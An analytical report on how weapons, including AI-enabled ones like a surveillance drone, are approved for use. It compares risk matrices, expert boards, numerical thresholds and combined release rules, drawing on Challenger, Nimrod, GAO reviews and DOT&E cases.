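Each hazard gets a severity and a probability, which together give a level of risk. The percentages in this table come from an appendix to the standard and refer to the life of one item, such as a single drone:

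| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (10% or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1% to 10%) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (0.1% to 1%) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (one in a million to 0.1%) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (below one in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

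A catastrophic accident causes a death, a permanent total disability or a loss of at least $10 million. A critical one causes a permanent partial disability, puts at least three people in hospital or causes a loss of at least $1 million. A marginal one makes someone miss a day's work or causes a loss of at least $100,000, and anything smaller is negligible. The standard also has grades for environmental damage. The percentages are examples, and a programme may use its own definitions if its service formally approves them.

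The level determines who has to accept the risk:

| Level of risk | Who accepts it | Must the users' representative agree? |
|---|---|---|
| High | The service's top acquisition official | Yes |
| Serious | The programme executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes | Yes |
| Medium or low | The programme manager | No |

Hegseth announced in November 2025 that "portfolio acquisition executives" would replace the programme executive officers in the middle row, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The new executives will presumably accept serious risks in their place.

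The table of probabilities determines how senior an official must be to accept a given risk, but it does not rule out any level of risk. The top acquisition official can accept even a high risk by signing for it. The approving official still has to judge whether the system is worth the risk.

### Where the matrix goes wrong

Suppose the drone's battery can catch fire in flight, and engineers estimate a 1 in 2,000 chance that a given drone will kill someone this way during its life. The hazard is catastrophic and its probability is remote, so the matrix rates the risk as serious. A parachute would reduce the chance to 1 in 20,000. The army plans to buy 4,000 drones, so the parachute would cut expected deaths from two to 0.2. But the rating would stay the same, because the "remote" band runs from one in a thousand to one in a million. A programme manager who looked only at the matrix would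 have no reason to pay for the parachute.

Near the edge of a band, a small difference in the estimate can change who may accept the risk. If the estimate for a deadly hazard falls from 0.11% to 0.09%, the risk drops from high to serious and a less senior official can accept it. An office under pressure may be tempted to lower its estimate by that much.

The matrix can also put risks in the wrong order. It rates a 2 in a million chance of losing $10 million as serious, although the expected loss is only $20. It rates a 0.9% chance of losing $900,000 as medium, although the expected loss is $8,100. People may reasonably give disasters more weight than their expected loss suggests, but probably not 400 times more. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that risk matrices in general have this problem and can sometimes rank risks worse than chance would.

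The estimates themselves are often judgements. By the formula for failure-free tests, a team would need about three million trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a hazard is "improbable". In practice, engineers reach that rating by analysing the design, looking at similar systems and relying on experience.

### Software: control and rigour

The standard treats software differently because nobody can estimate its probability of failure as they would for a pump or a battery. Pumps wear out at rates that engineers can look up, whereas software is usually written for one application and has no comparable history. The standard therefore replaces probability with the degree of control that the software has. Together with severity, this gives a criticality from 1, the most demanding, to 5:

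| What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls hardware, with no chance to intervene in time | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Controls hardware, but leaves time for an independent safeguard to act | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Issues commands that someone or something else must complete, with independent backups | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Gives people information for their decisions | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
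| Has no effect on safety | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The criticality determines the level of rigour, meaning the safety work the team must do. At criticality 1, engineers must analyse the requirements, architecture, detailed design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. At 2, they may skip analysing the code, and at 3, the detailed design as well. At 4, they only need to run safety tests, and at 5, no special safety work is necessary.

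Any work the team leaves unfinished counts as a high risk at criticality 1, serious at 2, medium at 3 and low at 4. The programme manager then has to pay for the missing work or ask the appropriate official to accept the risk.

The surveillance drone's recogniser only gives people information, but a false sighting could lead artillery to fire on friendly troops, so it is rated 3. A version that fires by itself, with no time for anyone to stop it, would be rated 1.

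This is a sensible way to decide where to spend effort, but it has two weaknesses when applied to machine learning. First, the prescribed work suits software that people wrote. Engineers could analyse every line of the recogniser's code and still not discover that it misses tanks in snow. For a learned model, equally rigorous work would have to cover the training data and the conditions in which the model fails.

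How much control the software has depends on how people behave. Requiring an operator to confirm each target is meant to limit that control. But if the operator confirms nearly everything, as tired or hurried people may, the software has more control than its category suggests.

### British approval under JSP 936

Britain's Ministry of Defence set out its rules for AI in JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, in November 2024. The rules apply to AI across the ministry, so they would cover both the surveillance drone and the armed version.

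A project team first assesses the ethical risks of its system against the ministry's principles, which concern human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm, and reliability. Each main part of the ministry, such as the Army, has a Responsible AI Senior Officer who is accountable for applying the principles. Projects with modest risks can get approval within their own organisation. Riskier projects go to more senior officials, and the riskiest can go to ministers.

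As in the American safety standard, the first assessment largely determines who makes the decision. But a British team grades ethical risk, which has no bands like "0.1% to 1%", so two teams could easily grade the same drone differently. One would then send it to a more senior approver.

The ministry's approvers can accept a risk but can't waive the law, so a new weapon still needs its Article 36 review. Safety rules also continue to apply alongside JSP 936. Where an activity could kill someone, Britain makes a "duty holder" personally accountable for the risk. The duty holder is usually a commander in the chain that operates the equipment, and must be satisfied that the risk is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. In the American system, acquisition officials accept risks, and the users' representative only has to agree to the larger ones. The British arrangement gives the decision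 to someone closer to the people at risk, but that person may also badly want the equipment.

### What NASA's managers believed about the shuttle

The best-known failure of expert approval led to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Rogers Commission that investigated the accident, wrote in an appendix to its report that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher estimates came from working engineers and the lower ones from managers. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose only one.

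NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two, or about 1 in 68, so the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was roughly right. The chance of losing at least two would have been about 39% if the true rate had been 1 in 100, and less than one in a million if it had been 1 in 100,000.

Feynman described asking three engineers and their manager to write down, separately, how likely an engine failure was to ruin a flight. Two of the engineers put it at about 1 in 200 and the third at 1 in 300. The manager wrote that it couldn't be quantified and that reliability was a matter of past experience, quality control and engineering judgement. When Feynman pressed for a number, the manager said 1 in 100,000. That was more than 300 times lower than any of the engineers' estimates, a disagreement hidden by the manager's first answer.

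Feynman also found that the managers treated earlier flights with the same fault as evidence that the fault was acceptable. But the shuttle programme had completed only 24 flights before Challenger's last. With a failure rate of 1% per flight, it would still have had a 79% chance of completing those 24 without a loss, so they were hardly any evidence for the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000.

The approval process for Challenger's last launch also failed in more ordinary ways. The rubber seals in the booster rockets had been leaking hot gas, so a NASA manager placed a formal constraint on launches, but then waived it for the six flights before Challenger's last one. On the evening before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against launching below about 12 degrees Celsius. NASA officials challenged the advice, and the company's managers reversed it after a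 private discussion. The Rogers Commission found that the officials who made the final decision did not know about the waivers or the original advice.

Better use of the data might have changed the decision. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989) later analysed the records available before the launch and estimated at least a 13% chance of a catastrophic seal failure at about −1°C, compared with about 2% at 16°C. During the discussion, people had concentrated on the flights with damaged seals and paid too little attention to the flights without damage, nearly all of which had taken place in warm weather.

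A British case shows that a written safety argument doesn't prevent this kind of mistake. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer had prepared a safety case for the aircraft, which the ministry's project team accepted and an independent adviser examined. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) found that the manufacturer had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. Everyone involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades. Britain introduced its system of duty holders after this review.

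### How well experts know what they know

The Challenger and Nimrod cases are famous because they went badly, so they can't show how often expert approval fails. Research on calibration provides broader evidence by measuring how well experts' stated confidence matches how often they are right.

Engineers have done poorly in some of these studies. Hynes and Vanmarcke (1976) asked seven well-known specialists how much more earth would make a test embankment collapse. Each specialist gave a range that was supposed to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, but none of the seven ranges contained it. If the specialists had been well calibrated and their errors independent, the chance of this would have been 1 in 128. Their errors were probably linked because they were all judging the same embankment, but the errors of a panel reviewing one weapon would be linked in the same way.

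More evidence comes from studies that ask experts questions from their own field whose answers the researchers know or will soon learn. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, reviewed 33 such studies with 320 experts. A standard statistical test rejected the hypothesis of good calibration for 227 of the experts. The usual fault is overconfidence, meaning ranges that are too narrow. Colson and Cooke favour giving more weight to experts who do well on the test questions, and an approving official could do the same with a panel's estimates.

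Experts can also forecast very well. Mandel and Barnes (2014) checked 1,514 forecasts from Canadian strategic intelligence reports against what happened. The analysts were good at telling likely events from unlikely ones, and their probabilities were close to the actual frequencies. When they were wrong, they were mostly too cautious. Senior analysts did better than junior ones.

Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, offer an explanation for such differences. Kahneman had studied errors of judgement and Klein had studied skilled firefighters, and they set out to find where they agreed. They concluded that people develop reliable intuition only if their field has regular patterns and they get enough feedback to learn them. Weather forecasters, for example, get regular feedback because they find out the next day whether it rained.

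A board that approves military AI has much worse conditions for learning. Suppose it approves four systems a year, and after five years two of the 20 have failed badly in service. The observed failure rate is 10%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 32%. By then, most of the original members will have changed jobs. The board also never finds out whether the systems it rejected would have worked well.

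The board can get faster feedback by practising on old cases. An evaluator could remove the names from 30 past test reports, including some on systems that later had serious problems, and ask the members to predict which systems had them. The evaluator could also delete an important test from a sound report and see whether anyone notices. These exercises would measure the members' skill at reading evidence, though members may read more carefully in an exercise than in a real review when busy.

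### Would another board decide the same way?

Even a well-calibrated board may not be consistent. Machine-learning researchers tested this on their own peer review in 2014, when the organisers of the NeurIPS conference sent 166 papers to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, report that the committees disagreed about 43 papers, or 26%. One committee rejected more than half of the papers that the other accepted. These were specialists judging work in their own field, and they were still inconsistent. The rate for a weapons board could be quite different, because a conference has a limited number of places and a board doesn't.

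A simple agreement rate can make boards look more consistent than they are. Suppose two boards each review the same 100 systems and approve 80. They both approve 67 and both reject 7, so they agree on 74%. If each had approved 80 systems at random, they would still have agreed on about 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa, a common measure, corrects for this by comparing the extra agreement with the most that was possible:

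(0.74 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.19

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, so these boards agree only slightly more than chance.

Requiring several approvals makes a review stricter, but how much stricter depends on whether the approvers judge independently. Suppose each of the three officials in the senior review would notice 70% of dangerously flawed weapons. If their judgements are independent and any one of them can block approval, together they will stop 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%. If all three rely on the same briefing, and it leaves out the important test, they may stop no more than the 70% that one official would. Requiring more approvals also blocks more good weapons. If each official wrongly objects to 10% of them, three independent officials will block about 27%.

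The chair can keep judgements independent by asking each approver for a written opinion before the meeting, as Feynman did with the engineers. The approvers should also hear directly from the testers, including any who disagree with the summary.

### Are the American gates staffed?

Approvers can't judge evidence that nobody has had time to collect or examine. The department's responsible-AI programme is supposed to help projects turn ethical principles into requirements and tests. A 2021 memorandum set six tenets for the programme, covering governance, trust, the product's life cycle, requirements, the wider AI community, and the workforce.

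In GAO's October 2026 survey, at most six of the ten projects had any requirements that matched these tenets. Seven respondents expected the system's outputs to be monitored continuously after deployment, according to EconoTimes. Six had identified risks in operational use. The survey ran from June to August 2025, and some projects were at an early stage, so some gaps may since have closed. But officials were describing their own projects, and an expectation of monitoring is weaker than a plan with people assigned to it.

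Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets come from a memo, "not a department instruction" (*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). A project that ignores them hasn't necessarily broken a rule. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a Marine Corps respondent said the responsible-AI tools weren't available on classified systems, and an Air Force respondent said suppliers' proprietary models revealed too little about their data and algorithms. Experts who can't see the training data have to rely on the supplier's description for much of it.

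The council that coordinates this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, which officials blamed on other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. Four parts of the department told GAO that they had problems during that time that collaboration could have helped with. The council still has no charter to say who does what or how often it meets. The office behind it has filled three of its ten posts and told GAO that it was unlikely to fill the rest during its reorganisation. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were incomplete. The department agreed with GAO's recommendations to write a charter and deal with the staffing, but NPR reports that it had done neither by 22 October.

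The director of operational test and evaluation has a more direct role in approvals. Under Directive 3000.09, the director evaluates whether autonomous weapons on the oversight list have been tested rigorously and realistically. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30. At the time, 106 of the 126 posts were filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

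Hegseth wrote in his memorandum that a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of the best systems to troops, and he estimated that the reorganisation would save $300 million a year. The complaint about duplication is plausible because each service has its own test agency. But the department had not given Congress an analysis to support the reorganisation as of May 2026, according to an August letter from members of Congress published by Senator Warren's office (2026).

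GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. By January 2026, authorised posts had risen again to 45, but the recovery was uneven across teams. The cyber team had nine posts, compared with ten before the cuts, while the land warfare team had five, down from 19.

The number of programmes on the oversight list also fell, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some had finished testing, merged or been cancelled, and the office decided it no longer needed to oversee others. But the number of programmes per authorised post rose from about two before the cuts to nearly four in January 2026. Staff told GAO that they had to take on more programmes, some in fields they didn't know, such as electronic warfare. They also lost access to a contractor's store of test data for about two months.

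The reorganisation also removed the senior deputy directors, who ranked roughly with two-star generals. Senator Warren's office quotes GAO's finding that these posts had put the testing office "on more equal standing" with the military leaders of weapon programmes. That standing could matter as much as the number of staff, because an expert who finds a serious fault in a general's programme needs enough authority to be heard.

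After staff cuts at the test office, GAO reported a greater risk that weapons will reach troops with undocumented faults, but it reported no confirmed case. Some of its evidence comes from staff who lost colleagues in the cuts and had reason to oppose them. However, the lack of a confirmed case is not very reassuring, because a smaller test office is less likely to find one.

The office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by 31 July 2026, according to the letter from members of Congress. Terrill (2026) reports in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the Pentagon defends the cuts to the office as a way to save money, while critics expect costly mistakes. Without the reports, outside researchers will find it much harder to compare the office's judgements with how the weapons later performed.

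## Thresholds or expert approval: the trade-offs and combined rules

Older annual reports by the director of operational test and evaluation (DOT&E), still available on other websites, describe several disputes in which a threshold and expert judgement supported different decisions. The disputes concern helmets, ships and aircraft rather than AI, and DOT&E chose which ones to describe, so the accounts tend to reflect well on it. Even so, they are some of the best public evidence on how both kinds of criteria hold up when money and schedules are at stake.

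### The case for thresholds

If an office sets a threshold before a test, it can't quietly adjust the limit to suit the result. DOT&E's *FY 2016 Annual Report* (2016) gives the example of the Enhanced Combat Helmet, whose maker wanted to change its production to make more helmets. In the test that followed, too many bullets went through. Because DOT&E had already approved the limits, the helmet failed, and the maker switched to a different shell material. If officials had seen the results first, with soldiers waiting for helmets, they might have tolerated a few more penetrations.

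Someone still has to choose the threshold, often before anyone knows much about the system. The first reliability requirement for a new light army vehicle was 4,500 miles between serious failures, far more than comparable vehicles achieved. After DOT&E and others advised on what was achievable and what missions needed, the users' representatives cut it to 2,400. A vehicle that went 3,000 miles between serious failures would have failed the first requirement but met the second. CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) recommends that programme offices keep revising their measures for AI systems with testers and operators, because technical scores may not match performance in operations. An office can do this and still fix its thresholds in advance if it makes revisions between tests and freezes the numbers before each one.

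Outsiders can also check whether a system meets a numerical threshold. The US Navy required an uncrewed minehunting vehicle to run for 75 hours between mission failures. DOT&E calculated 31.3 hours from tests in 2013, while Navy officials told Congress that reliability was "substantially exceeding requirements". Because the requirement was a number rather than just "good reliability", anyone with the data could see who was right. Even so, the Navy did not cancel the programme until early 2016, and in the meantime the Pentagon's acquisition office published a discredited estimate of 75.3 hours.

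A threshold that anyone can check may not measure whether a system can do its mission. The key requirements for the P-8A, a naval patrol aircraft, covered its reliability, radios, self-protection and ability to carry torpedoes, but not its ability to find a submarine. In DOT&E's *FY 2013 Annual Report* (2014), the director, Michael Gilmore, wrote that an aircraft could meet all of them and have "no mission capability whatsoever". The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy’s new surveillance plane is full of flaws* (2014) reported his finding that the P-8A was not yet effective in two of its main missions, hunting submarines and wide-area reconnaissance. Days later, in January 2014, the commander of the Pacific Fleet said the aircraft was exceeding its key requirements "by a wide margin", according to *Top Weapons Buyer Disputes P-8 Testing Woes* (2014). Both men could have been right, because the commander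 was describing the key requirements and Gilmore was describing performance in those missions.

A common threshold also treats programmes alike. A drone from a small company with no contacts in the Pentagon has to find the same share of vehicles as one from a large contractor. But every supplier then knows what to aim for. If the requirement covers only vehicles in daylight at two kilometres, developers have little reason to work on performance at dusk. Volkswagen took this to an extreme with diesel cars whose software recognised official emissions tests and cut pollution only during them.

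Developers can meet a requirement without cheating and still miss its purpose. The US Army planned to buy sensors that would warn infantry of enemy activity. For some of them, the key requirement was a picture in which a face was recognisable at a set distance. There was no requirement for how far away or how often the sensors should detect people. Many sensors met their requirements but were of little use to soldiers, and in realistic tests the enemy easily spotted the large antennas that sent the pictures back. The army cancelled part of the programme.

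Testers can make tuning less rewarding by measuring more than whether a system meets the threshold. Gilmore argued that operational tests should measure how performance varies across all the conditions of use, and that checking a requirement is only a small part of this. He also preferred quantities such as time and distance to pass-or-fail results, and estimated that measuring them could cut the size of a test by at least half. For the drone, testers could record the distance at which the recogniser first marks each vehicle, instead of only whether it marks the vehicle at two kilometres. They could still apply the threshold afterwards, and would also know how quickly performance falls off beyond two kilometres.

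Finally, a number can help people resist pressure. When the Navy wanted to save money by firing six missiles instead of 12 in a test of a new anti-ship weapon, Gilmore refused, citing a statistical analysis that put the minimum at 12, and the Navy accepted this. But officials who can't dispute a result may change the requirement instead. DOT&E's *F-35 JSF* reports that, because of test results, the fighter programme announced it would lower the F-35A's required turning performance from 5.3 to 4.6 g and allow eight more seconds for acceleration from Mach 0.8 to 1.2. The light vehicle's requirement also fell, but early in the programme and for a reason based on its mission. The F-35A may have been usable at 4.6 g, but a supplier who expects the requirement to change after a bad result has less reason to meet it.

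### The case for expert approval

Experts can consider circumstances that the requirement doesn't cover. The Virginia-class submarine missed two of its key thresholds in operational testing, but DOT&E judged it effective because it did at least as well as the older Los Angeles class in every mission. A rule that required it to meet every key threshold would have kept the Navy using older submarines that were no better.

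Experts can also notice what a test plan has left out. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, the office in charge of new mine-resistant vehicles planned to test them only against explosions of the size specified in the requirement, although troops were already meeting larger bombs. DOT&E insisted on larger charges, which revealed serious weaknesses, as well as stark differences between versions of the vehicle that the smaller charges would have hidden. Engineers then modified vehicles already in the field, which DOT&E believes probably saved lives. In this case the experts contributed a better test, and its results convinced everyone else.

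Expert approval is slow, however. If developers updated the system behind each of the Department of Defense's 378 uses of AI four times a year, a board would face 1,512 decisions a year. At one decision per working day, it could make about 250. A computer could run a threshold test on most of those updates overnight, so an office with many updates needs numerical thresholds, if only to pick out the few updates the board should review.

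An expert judgement is also hard for outsiders to audit unless the experts give their reasons. Anyone with the data could repeat DOT&E's comparison of the two classes of submarine. But if an official writes only that the remaining risk is acceptable, outsiders have no analysis to check, and another official who disagrees can't tell whether the two of them differ about the facts or about how much risk to accept.

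Experts can also come under pressure, as they did before Challenger's last launch. The army resisted DOT&E's reporting of the vehicles' weaknesses, and an official whose next promotion depended on the army might have given way. Gilmore did not work for the services whose weapons he tested, and in the dispute over the missiles he could also point to a calculation. Experts are probably most reliable when they are independent of the services and have a calculation to support their judgement. Most programme managers who accept risks on their own authority lack that independence.

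### When waiting costs lives

Both test thresholds and expert boards can delay a useful system, which can't help anyone while it waits for approval. Suppose the drone would save an average of one soldier's life a month by warning patrols about enemy armour, and a full test takes three months. There is a 20% chance of a hidden fault that would lead to ten deaths before anyone noticed it, and the test would catch 80% of such faults. On average, the test would prevent 0.2 × 0.8 × 10, or 1.6, deaths, while the delay would lead to three. On these figures, the army should field the drone without waiting for the test.

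The answer changes if the platoon already has a drone nearly as good. If the new one would save only 0.2 lives a month, the wait would lead to 0.6 more deaths and the test would be worth it. The argument from delay therefore depends on what troops are using now, how likely a serious fault is and how quickly someone would notice it. It also holds only if the army has to choose between testing and fielding, which isn't always true. Mine-resistant vehicles, for example, were tested quickly while they were being urgently purchased.

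The argument became official policy on 9 January, when the Department of War (2026) issued its AI strategy. In it, Hegseth describes military AI as a race in which moving too slowly is a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". This is the reasoning behind the Barrier Removal Board, which can waive testing rules, and the 30-day target for new models, which becomes a main criterion for buying them.

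This has some merit. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), who criticise the strategy in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, agree that many of the barriers were overdue for removal. They also report that American forces used an AI model to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign against Iran. If the targets were the right ones, that is a large gain in speed.

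But the strategy doesn't estimate either risk, and the balance between them can't be the same for every system. Releasing a document-summarising tool late wastes some staff time, and releasing it too early may do little more harm. With an autonomous weapon, either mistake could do great harm. The strategy also sets numerical targets. Hegseth orders the department to measure how fast its priority projects deploy and to rank other AI projects by speed and impact, but he sets no maximum error rate for models. If developers tune their models to what testers score, programme managers will probably tune their projects for speed.

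Critics mainly object to the idea that each safeguard slows adoption. *Governance as a "Blocker"*, a legal commentary, argues that the strategy turns oversight from a baseline into an exception that officials can negotiate. Kane and Chaudhry add that rushed evaluation may defeat its own purpose, because operators who don't know how a model fails will learn to distrust it and work around it. GAO similarly calls responsible development critical to quick and confident adoption. This is plausible, but the critics support it mostly with reasoning. Kane and Chaudhry also warn that fluent, precise recommendations make operators defer too much, so one unit might follow an untested model blindly while another ignores it. Either outcome would be a reason to test with real operators.

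Kane and Chaudhry note that the department missed its July deadline for first demonstrations of the priority projects, so removing barriers had evidently not eliminated every cause of delay.

There is better evidence on whether testing causes delays. DOT&E's *Reasons Behind Program Delays* (2014) examined 115 programmes that had slipped by at least six months:

| Cause of delay (most programmes had several) | Programmes | Share |
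|---|---|---|
| Faults in the system that tests revealed | 87 | 76% |
| Funding, scheduling or management | 72 | 63% |
| Manufacturing, software or integration | 61 | 53% |
| Trouble carrying out the tests, such as a missing target or ship | 26 | 23% |

All 26 programmes in the bottom row had at least one other cause of delay. Testing is rarely the sole cause of delay, and an earlier GAO review, summarised in POGO's *Congressional Watchdog Confirms Weapon-Testing Benefits*, found that it makes up a relatively small part of a programme's cost. However, DOT&E was defending its own work, and the programmes were not AI projects. Its defence also has a gap, because a fault that testers find still delays the system, and some units would rather have a faulty system now than a sound one in two years.

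The Patriot air-defence system shows how hard that choice can be. In 2002 its newest version failed to meet all its key thresholds, but the army used it in Iraq the next year. It did well against simple Iraqi missiles, as expected from the tests. It also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. Withholding it would have saved the airmen but exposed other troops to the missiles. The missed thresholds may have had nothing to do with the shootdowns, but an approval limited to the uses the tests had supported might have kept most of the protection at less risk to friendly pilots.

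### Four ways to combine numbers and judgement

An office doesn't have to choose between thresholds and experts. Four combined rules differ mainly in what happens when a result is poor:

| Rule | What happens after a poor result | How the rule is likely to go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical floor | Nobody may approve the system | It blocks a system that would have helped |
| Number with a written override | A named official may approve it and must explain why | Overrides become routine |
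| Assurance case | The author must show why the system is still acceptable for a stated use | A persuasive document covers a weak argument |
| Limited release | The system stays at its present stage or goes back one | The first users carry the risk, and "temporary" use becomes permanent |

#### A floor below which nobody may approve

Under this rule, experts can reject a system that passes the test but can't approve one that fails. It suits failures that would be intolerable in any circumstances, such as a helmet stopping too few bullets. Applying it to the two thresholds the submarine missed would have been a mistake. An office should therefore set few floors, each well below the performance it hopes for.

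The plan also has to specify what happens when there is no result, because a minimum threshold gives no protection if officials treat "not shown" as a pass. Of 26 systems that had late operational tests in fiscal 2016, 11 met their reliability requirements, and about seven could not be judged because there was too little data or no requirement. Over three years, 13% of reliability requirements had a planned test shorter than the requirement, such as a 50-hour test of a vehicle that must run 75 hours between failures.

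#### A number with a written override

Under one combined rule, the office sets a numerical threshold before the test, and a named official may approve a system that misses it only by signing a statement of the reasons. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (Pistillo and Stix, 2025) similarly recommends that agencies set acceptable failure rates in advance but use them to identify clearly intolerable results, not as strict limits.

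The written reasons make the judgement easier to audit, and outsiders can count the overrides. If officials override nine misses out of ten, the threshold no longer works as a limit, as happened with the launch constraint on the shuttle's seals. The office can slow the drift towards routine overrides by requiring a more senior signature for each further override and by giving every override an end date. It should also compare the service records of systems approved by override with those of systems that met the threshold. If both groups do equally well, the threshold was probably too strict.

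#### An assurance case

An assurance case consists of claims about what must be true for the system to be acceptable in a particular use, evidence from what testers and others have observed, and an argument for why that evidence supports the claims.

For the drone, one claim might be that the recogniser will find at least 90% of the armoured vehicles in a certain valley in full daylight in summer. The evidence would include its score on the independent test set. The argument might be that the score applies to the valley because the ground and vehicles are similar to those in the test set, and the testers used the compressed model that runs on the drone. If they instead used the larger model on the developers' computers, the argument would fail even if the evidence were accurate.

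*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* describes what goes wrong when claims, evidence or a sound argument linking them is missing. Claims without evidence give people unfounded confidence. Evidence without claims satisfies a process but doesn't help anyone decide. If there are claims and evidence but no sound argument, the system looks assured although nobody has examined whether the test results carry over to real use. This fault is the hardest to spot because the file looks complete.

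People who write assurance cases usually want the system approved, as those who wrote the Nimrod aircraft's safety case did. An office can partly correct for this by paying an independent reviewer to list ways the argument could be wrong and requiring the writers to answer each one. Even a sound case doesn't determine how much risk is acceptable.

#### Limited release that widens with evidence

Under the fourth rule, a system goes first to a few users in easy conditions, then to more as evidence comes in. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, supports this kind of approach in its *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024) because people learn a great deal about a system after its formal tests end. The board wants testing to continue through training and operations.

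The Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, Frank Kendall, defended the P-8A on similar grounds. In HRANA's *Kendall Pushes Back on Criticism of Navy’s P-8A Poseidon*, he accepts that DOT&E's report was factually correct but says the plan had always been to field a basic version and add capabilities later. That is reasonable if units use the early version only for what it can do. Six of the aircraft had already gone to Japan, where people expected them to look for Chinese submarines.

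Field use also produces evidence only about the conditions in which the system is used. In 2010 the Navy sent a kit for arming tanker aircraft to war without a formal operational test, and later argued that combat had proved it. DOT&E examined the combat record and found plenty of data on daytime attacks against stationary targets from one altitude, but very little on night attacks, moving targets or other altitudes. More of the same missions would not have filled those gaps, so a plan for limited release has to schedule tests of any conditions to be added later.

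Approving a system in stages can also delay the final decision for years. After the Patriot's test results in 2002, the army put off the decision on full production and kept buying missiles in two-year lots. It still hadn't made that decision by 2014.

### A release rule for the drone

The four rules can be combined, since each can cover a weakness in another. The following rule is for the unarmed surveillance drone, which a reconnaissance platoon will fly over open country in summer. The army writes it into the test master plan before the test. The test set has 400 pictures of vehicles, each from a different flight.

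| Part | Condition | Measured or judged | Who may set it aside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor for recall | The recogniser finds at least 353 of the 400 vehicles | Measured | Nobody |
| Floor for the operator's check | In 299 attempts under fault conditions, no sighting goes out without an operator's confirmation | Measured | Nobody |
| Target for recall | The recogniser finds at least 371 of the 400 vehicles | Measured | The approving official, in writing |
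| Target for false alarms | There are no more than six an hour over empty country | Measured | The approving official, in writing |
| Benefit to the platoon | Operators find enough extra vehicles with the recogniser to justify using it | The gain is measured; whether it is enough is judged | The approving official decides |
| Assurance case | An independent reviewer accepts the argument that the tests apply to the platoon's area | Judged | Nobody, but the official may narrow the area |
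| First stage | One platoon flies ten drones for 90 days, then the approval lapses unless someone renews it | Judged | Nobody may extend it without a review |
| Wider release | In video from the first stage, the recogniser has missed no more than 12 of 200 vehicles, and the reviewer has examined every serious incident | The misses are measured; the incidents are judged | Nobody |

Meeting the recall floor gives 95% confidence that the recogniser's true recall is at least 85%. Meeting the target, or staying within the limit of 12 misses in 200, gives the same confidence that it is at least 90%.

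Suppose the recogniser finds 370 of the 400 vehicles, well above the floor but one short of the target. It raises four false alarms an hour, and no unconfirmed sighting is passed on.

The supplier points out that one of the 30 missed vehicles was under a net with only its gun barrel showing, and asks the team to remove the picture. The recogniser's score would then be 370 out of 399, which would meet the target. The team refuses because two people had labelled the picture as a vehicle before the test, under rules that the supplier had accepted. If the picture is unfair, the office can change the labelling rules for the next test.

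A near miss like this isn't strong evidence that the recogniser is bad. One with a true recall of 93% would find at least 371 vehicles only a little over 60% of the time. The approving official therefore looks at where the misses occurred. The plan had listed light as a condition to report separately:

| | Vehicles | Found by the recogniser | Found by operators without it | Found by operators using it |
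|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full daylight | 340 | 328 | 271 | 330 |
| Dusk | 60 | 42 | 41 | 43 |
| Total | 400 | 370 | 312 | 373 |

In full daylight, operators using the recogniser miss 10 vehicles instead of 69, but at dusk it hardly helps them. Holding the drone back until the supplier fixes the dusk problem would therefore deprive the platoon of considerable help by day, while forbidding its use at dusk would deprive them of almost none. It matters that the plan named light in advance, because an office that could drop any condition after seeing the results could always raise its score by dropping the worst one.

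The independent reviewer accepts the assurance case for open ground but not for villages, because the test set contains very few vehicles parked beside buildings. The official signs an override that allows one platoon to use the recogniser for 90 days in full daylight and away from villages. The statement records the missed target, the reason for accepting it and the two restrictions. At dusk, operators will switch the recogniser off and search the video by eye. The supplier may add dusk and village pictures to the training data, but the retrained model will need a new test with new pictures.

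Another official might reasonably refuse to sign, for example because platoons in a hurry tend to ignore time-of-day restrictions. Under the rule, the two officials can still disagree, but only about a few questions that both can answer in writing, and neither can dispute the count.

If the recogniser had scored 340, it would have fallen below the floor, and the official would have had to withhold it from the platoon even though it found 28 more vehicles than operators did by eye. An army that considers this outcome unacceptable should set a lower floor before the test.
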